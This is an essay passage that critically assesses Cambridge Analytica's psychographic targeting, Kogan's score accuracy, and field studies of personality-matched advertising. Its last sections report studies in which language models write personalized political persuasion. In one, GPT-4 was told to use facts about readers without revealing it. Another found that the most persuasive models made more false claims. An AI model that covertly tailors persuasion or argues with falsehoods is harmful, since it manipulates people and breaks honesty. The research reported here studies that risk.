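By July 2018 Kosinski was calling the fight for privacy "a lost war". He told The Guardian that the scandal had created an illusion that governments could protect people's data. Society, he said, should instead make the "post-privacy era" a decent place to live. He had also told Morgan that universities should relax their own privacy rules so that academics could find out what companies were doing in secret.

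Five months later, Kosinski asked politicians to step in. *Congress May Have Fallen for Facebook's Trap, but You Don't Have To* (Kosinski, 2018), a New York Times op-ed of 12 December, attacked Mark Zuckerberg's assurance to the Senate that Facebook does not sell data. Zuckerberg had given the example of a ski shop that pays Facebook to show an advertisement to women. Kosinski pointed out that the shop then knows that everyone who arrives through that advertisement is a woman. An advertiser that runs a separate advertisement for, say, recently married liberal Latina women in San Antonio without a college education learns all of that about each visitor from a single click.

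Kosinski is right about the leak, whether or not one calls it selling. Facebook does not give the advertiser a name, but a visitor who buys something usually does, and the shop can then add the traits its ad targeted to her customer record. Kosinski wanted users to see which of their traits an advertiser had chosen, and a warning that clicking would reveal them, before they reached the advertiser's site. He did not trust Facebook to do this voluntarily and called on policymakers to "protect citizens' privacy". This request seems inconsistent with his view that the fight for privacy is lost, unless he hopes that regulation can slow the loss.

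In a 2025 interview with Keen On America, Kosinski was milder towards Facebook, saying it had not been malicious but had failed to understand how intrusive its technology was. His website says his work "resulted in" the record $5 billion fine that the Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019, which understates the role of Wylie and the reporters who broke the story.

In 2025 Kosinski still doubted that complete privacy was possible, and he wanted social and legal systems that make losing it less dangerous. This is sensible where a country can pass such laws, but it offers much less to a gay man in Iran, because the government that might expose him would also punish him.

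## Tests of whether the psychographic targeting worked

Personality targeting could have won votes only if Kogan's scores were accurate enough to distinguish one kind of voter from another, a campaign used them, and advertisements tailored to a voter's personality persuaded people better than ordinary ones.

### The accuracy of Kogan's scores

In the email that The Outline published, Kogan put the correlation between his predicted scores and people's measured scores at about 0.3 for all five traits. He had a reason to give a low number, because useless data could not have swung an election, but 0.3 is believable. It is close to what the 2013 paper found for most traits, and *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of attempts to predict personality from Facebook data, found an average of 0.34.

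The Outline misread a correlation of 0.3 as 30 percent accuracy and wrongly told its readers that the model was basically no better than flipping a coin. A model with a correlation of 0.3 puts about 60 percent of random pairs of people in the right order, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

Kogan gave the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee a better illustration, which was to guess the ages of Americans, who are 41 on average, with a model that predicts age only as well as his model predicted personality. The figures in years below are Kogan's, and the multipliers are the standard formulas that reproduce them.

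| Way of guessing | Error as a multiple of the real spread in ages | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Say that everyone is 41 | 1 | 19 years |
| Guess at random from the real range of ages | √2 = 1.41 | 27 years |
| Best prediction with r = 0.3 | √(1 − r²) = 0.95 | 18 years |
| The same prediction, stretched to look realistic | √(2(1 − r)) = 1.18 | 22 years |

The best prediction is only a year more accurate than guessing that everyone is 41. When the evidence is weak, the safest guess is near the average, so the model predicts that nearly everyone is middle-aged. Personality profiles that rated 30 million people as about average would disappoint a client who had paid for them, and Kogan wrote that he had spread the scores out to look more realistic.

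Stretching the predicted scores to match the spread of the real ones restores the variety but often gives extreme scores to the wrong people. If both sets of scores have variance σ² and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the difference between them is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², or 2σ²(1 − r). That is larger than σ², the error from calling everyone average, whenever r is below 0.5, as it was for every trait in the 2013 paper.

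Kogan also told MPs in writing that the scores were right about all five traits for about 1 percent of people and wrong about all five for about 6 percent. He did not define "right". Suppose it means placing someone in the correct third of the population (low, middle or high) on each trait. Guessing would then get all five traits right for 0.4 percent of people and all five wrong for 13 percent. Scores with r = 0.3 find the correct third about 42 percent of the time, so if the traits are independent, they would get all five right for 1.3 percent of people and all five wrong for 6.6 percent. Those figures are close to Kogan's, so he was probably describing a weak model that beats guessing.

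An advertiser can also tolerate errors about individuals, as long as the targeted group differs from the average in the right direction. Suppose a campaign sends an advertisement for extraverts to the fifth of people with the highest predicted extraversion. If the predictions were perfect, that group would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the predictions correlate with actual extraversion at r = 0.3, the group averages 0.3 × 1.4, or about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about a third of its members are less extraverted than the average person.

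Stretching the scores does no harm here because it keeps everyone in the same order. A campaign that assumed everyone was average, as in Kogan's comparison, would have no way to choose who should get the advertisement. Kogan partly conceded this when he told MPs that predicting any one person was impossible but predicting people in aggregate had some value.

It is less clear what the scores measured. Matthew Hindman, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, asked Kogan how the model worked and described it in The Conversation in 2018. Hindman wrote that it resembled the systems Netflix uses to recommend films. It reduced Likes to a few components, much as the 2013 paper had, and these mixed personality with age, race, gender and politics. Hindman thought it worked about as well as the usual demographic targeting of voters. His assessment was more favorable than Kogan's,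 but campaigns usually have demographic data already, so the model may have added little.

### What Cambridge Analytica did with the scores

Nix's boasts were a sales pitch. Wylie told The Observer that the firm had built models to target people's "inner demons", but his importance as a whistle-blower depended partly on how dangerous the firm was.

The people who denied that psychographics was used or worked had interests of their own. Cambridge Analytica told Das Magazin that it was "hardly used at all", and The New York Times reported in March 2017 that the firm's executives conceded they had never used it for Trump. The technique had become an embarrassment by then. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital advertising and presumably wanted credit for the advertising himself, said on CBS's 60 Minutes that he didn't think psychographics worked.

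The evidence is better for the firm's earlier clients. Kogan told MPs that SCL had admitted to him that it used his data for Ted Cruz. Emails that Wylie gave the committee also connect Kogan's surveys in the summer of 2014 to work for former ambassador John Bolton's political fund, which was backing candidates in Arkansas, North Carolina and New Hampshire. Kogan said he had known only which states SCL wanted.

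According to The New York Times, more than half of the Oklahoma voters whom the firm had identified as Cruz supporters in one early test preferred another candidate, and the Cruz campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. The firm had failed to predict voting intentions, which should be easier to predict than neuroticism. Kogan had heard secondhand that the campaign was unhappy, and he doubted that SCL would have risked a lawsuit from Facebook to reuse a dataset that had disappointed a client.

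A reporter quoted in *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?* (Sutton, 2018) wrote that most of the firm's clients hired it because they thought this was the way to get money from the Mercers, a family of Republican donors.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had the best access to the firm's internal records. It seized computers under warrant, and in a letter to Parliament in October 2020 it reported on 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents (ICO, 2020). SCL's marketing claimed over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought "may have been an exaggeration". In September 2015, SCL's holdings included personality data on 30 million people, with ten data points each, and commercial voter and consumer files on up to 160 million.

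SCL's analysts used ordinary methods, mostly downloading free, widely used software and trying different models until one predicted well. The ICO thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data was used to train the models, and it found that some staff also doubted them. Internal messages also showed concern about the gap between the firm's public claims and its actual work.

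SCL did, however, merge the scores with its voter files and use the combined data to predict characteristics such as partisanship and to sort people into groups for political advertising. Some of this drew on Likes for pages such as "Obama the worst president in US history", and a theory of personality isn't needed to guess how people who like that page will vote.

The ICO suspected that the 2016 presidential campaign had used some of Kogan's data but could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had done so. It also found evidence suggesting that SCL had applied similar models, including predicted personality traits, to data from the Republican National Committee. If SCL did so, the word "never" in the denial was too strong.

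The letter is clearer about Brexit. The ICO found that the firm had no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. Kogan's data could not have helped, because SCL had received only his data on Americans. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a study of personality-based political advertising, still says in its introduction that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the Vote Leave campaign.

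Kogan argued that using his scores for Facebook advertising would have been incompetent. A campaign could instead survey 10,000 people, give Facebook the email addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted and ask it to find similar users. Facebook would search all its users, using far more data than Likes, whereas Kogan's scores covered about 15 percent of the population. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), given to a US Senate subcommittee, he said there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign.

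He is probably right about Facebook advertising, but campaigns also reach voters in other ways. According to the ICO, SCL had also commissioned a tool called Ripon to help with door-to-door, telephone and email canvassing in the 2014 elections. Kogan's scores could have been useful for canvassing because they were attached to voter records, which contain the names and addresses canvassers need.

Some scholars think the firm could have affected the 2016 result. In *Could Cambridge Analytica Have Delivered Donald Trump's 2016 Presidential Victory?*, the anthropologist Laterza (2021) criticizes the mathematician David Sumpter for dismissing the possibility after looking at personality profiling alone. Laterza argues that the firm combined data with close study of the communities it targeted, and that critics should judge all its methods together. He admits that a definite answer is unlikely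 because researchers cannot examine the firm's models and data, but he sees some hope in a database on almost 200 million voters. Channel 4 News said in 2020 that it had obtained this database from the firm, and connected it to efforts to discourage Black Americans from voting.

Laterza is right that a firm can matter even if its most famous product doesn't work. But Trump won by about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and many things could have changed a result that close. Calling the firm's influence "possible" is therefore a weak claim. Laterza's case also has less to do with Facebook personality scores the more it relies on the firm's other methods, since a campaign that wants to keep Black voters at home can select them by race without knowing their personalities.

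### Cosmetics, crosswords and bubbles

The main evidence that personality targeting works outside the laboratory comes from Kosinski's own group. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues described three advertising campaigns they ran on Facebook, which reached about 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find the Likes whose fans scored highest or lowest on a trait. They then classified each person by a single Like, treating people associated with "Stargate" or "Computers" as introverted and people associated with "Making People Laugh" as extraverted.

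For the first campaign, the researchers wrote introverted and extraverted advertisements for a British beauty retailer and showed both kinds to women in both audiences. The second campaign did the same with openness, for a crossword app. The third had only one audience, players of games like Farmville, whom they judged to be introverted on average. Some players saw the usual advertisement for a bubble-shooting game ("Ready? FIRE!") and others saw a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day?").

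| Product | Advertisement | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Matched to personality | 1,576,505 | 5,210 | 238 |
| Cosmetics | Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 5,136 | 152 |
| Crossword app | Matched to personality | 47,487 | 723 | 314 |
| Crossword app | Mismatched | 36,689 | 407 | 186 |
| Bubble game | Tailored to introverts | 209,480 | 1,537 | 784 |
| Bubble game | Usual version | 324,770 | 1,830 | 1,053 |

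Matching advertisements to personality raised cosmetics purchases by 54 percent, from about 10 to 15 per 100,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks, so the whole effect came from what women did after clicking. The effect was mostly among introverts, who made 121 purchases after seeing the introverted advertisement and 62 after seeing the extraverted one, with about 762,000 women seeing each.

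In the crossword test, too, matching showed a clear benefit in only one group. People low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the matched advertisement than after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing the matched advertisement, though that difference could easily be chance. The bubble game is the weakest test because the gentler advertisement may have been better overall, though the researchers report a check for this in their supplement.

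Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online advertising, raised a more serious problem in a 2018 letter to PNAS. In a proper experiment, researchers randomly assign people to each version. Here the researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw each advertisement, and it favors people it predicts will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience of Stargate fans can therefore reach different people within it. If the quiet advertisement reached keener shoppers, it would sell more cosmetics even if its wording made no difference.

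Matz and her coauthors replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The original paper had already controlled for age, and for gender too in the crossword campaign, but Facebook has much more data than that on its users. The matched advertisement sold more cosmetics in both audiences, which supports the researchers, because the software would have had to show a different advertisement to the keener shoppers in each audience. That isn't far-fetched, though, since the software is designed to find the right people for each advertisement. In the crossword campaign's low-openness audience, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926, which doesn't look like a random split. The experiments make it plausible that matching increases sales, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

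Votes are also harder to win than cosmetics sales, because most voters already have a party. Even if matching changed votes at the rate at which it sold cosmetics, about five per 100,000, showing matched advertisements to all 30 million people whom Kogan scored would change only about 1,600 votes nationwide. A real campaign would repeat its advertisements, which might raise the number. But Sutton cites a meta-analysis which found that canvassing, mail and other kinds of campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections, so making such contact 50 percent more effective would still leave the average at zero. Tom Stafford, a psychologist whom Sutton quotes, thought that any real effect was more likely to be on whether people voted at all.

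### Tailored political messages

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how much targeting adds to the persuasiveness of political advertising in a 2023 paper in PNAS. They first tried out many advertisements on American policy issues and used machine learning to work out which worked best on whom. They then compared targeting on this basis with simpler strategies, including showing everyone the single best advertisement. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, targeting did better by 70 percent or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they tested. Targeting by several characteristics also did no better than targeting by one, so there was little sign that a campaign needs a detailed psychological profile.

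Language models have made it cheap to write a separate message for every voter, which used to be too expensive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found in experiments with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had written for a psychological profile were more influential than messages that were not personalized. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found a small advantage for political advertisements that fitted the reader's personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that showing a pop-up warning with such advertisements did not remove the advantage. However, people who find an advertisement persuasive may still not change their vote.

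In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran a harder test, comparing tailored messages with untailored ones written to be as persuasive as possible. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to write arguments of about 200 words on political issues. For some of the 8,587 participants, they gave it facts about the reader and told it to use them without revealing that it was doing so. For others, they gave it false facts, or gave it no facts and asked for the most persuasive message it could write. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, and those written without information about the reader moved it by 6.2. The difference could be due to chance, but the study found no sign that tailoring helped.

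Tailoring did better in live debates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the debates that had a winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Unlike an advertisement, however, a debater can respond to what the other person says.

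A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in Science in 2025, found little benefit from personalization even in conversation. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it how to argue raised it by as much as 27 percent. Personalization added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, which were more often false.

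The models in these studies used what people had said about themselves. Cambridge Analytica used predictions that had a correlation of 0.3 with people's actual traits, so the people it identified as extraverts would have been, on average, only 30 percent as far above the mean in extraversion as people selected by their actual scores. If the benefit of a matched message is proportional to the trait, the firm would have gained only about 30 percent of what tailoring can add.
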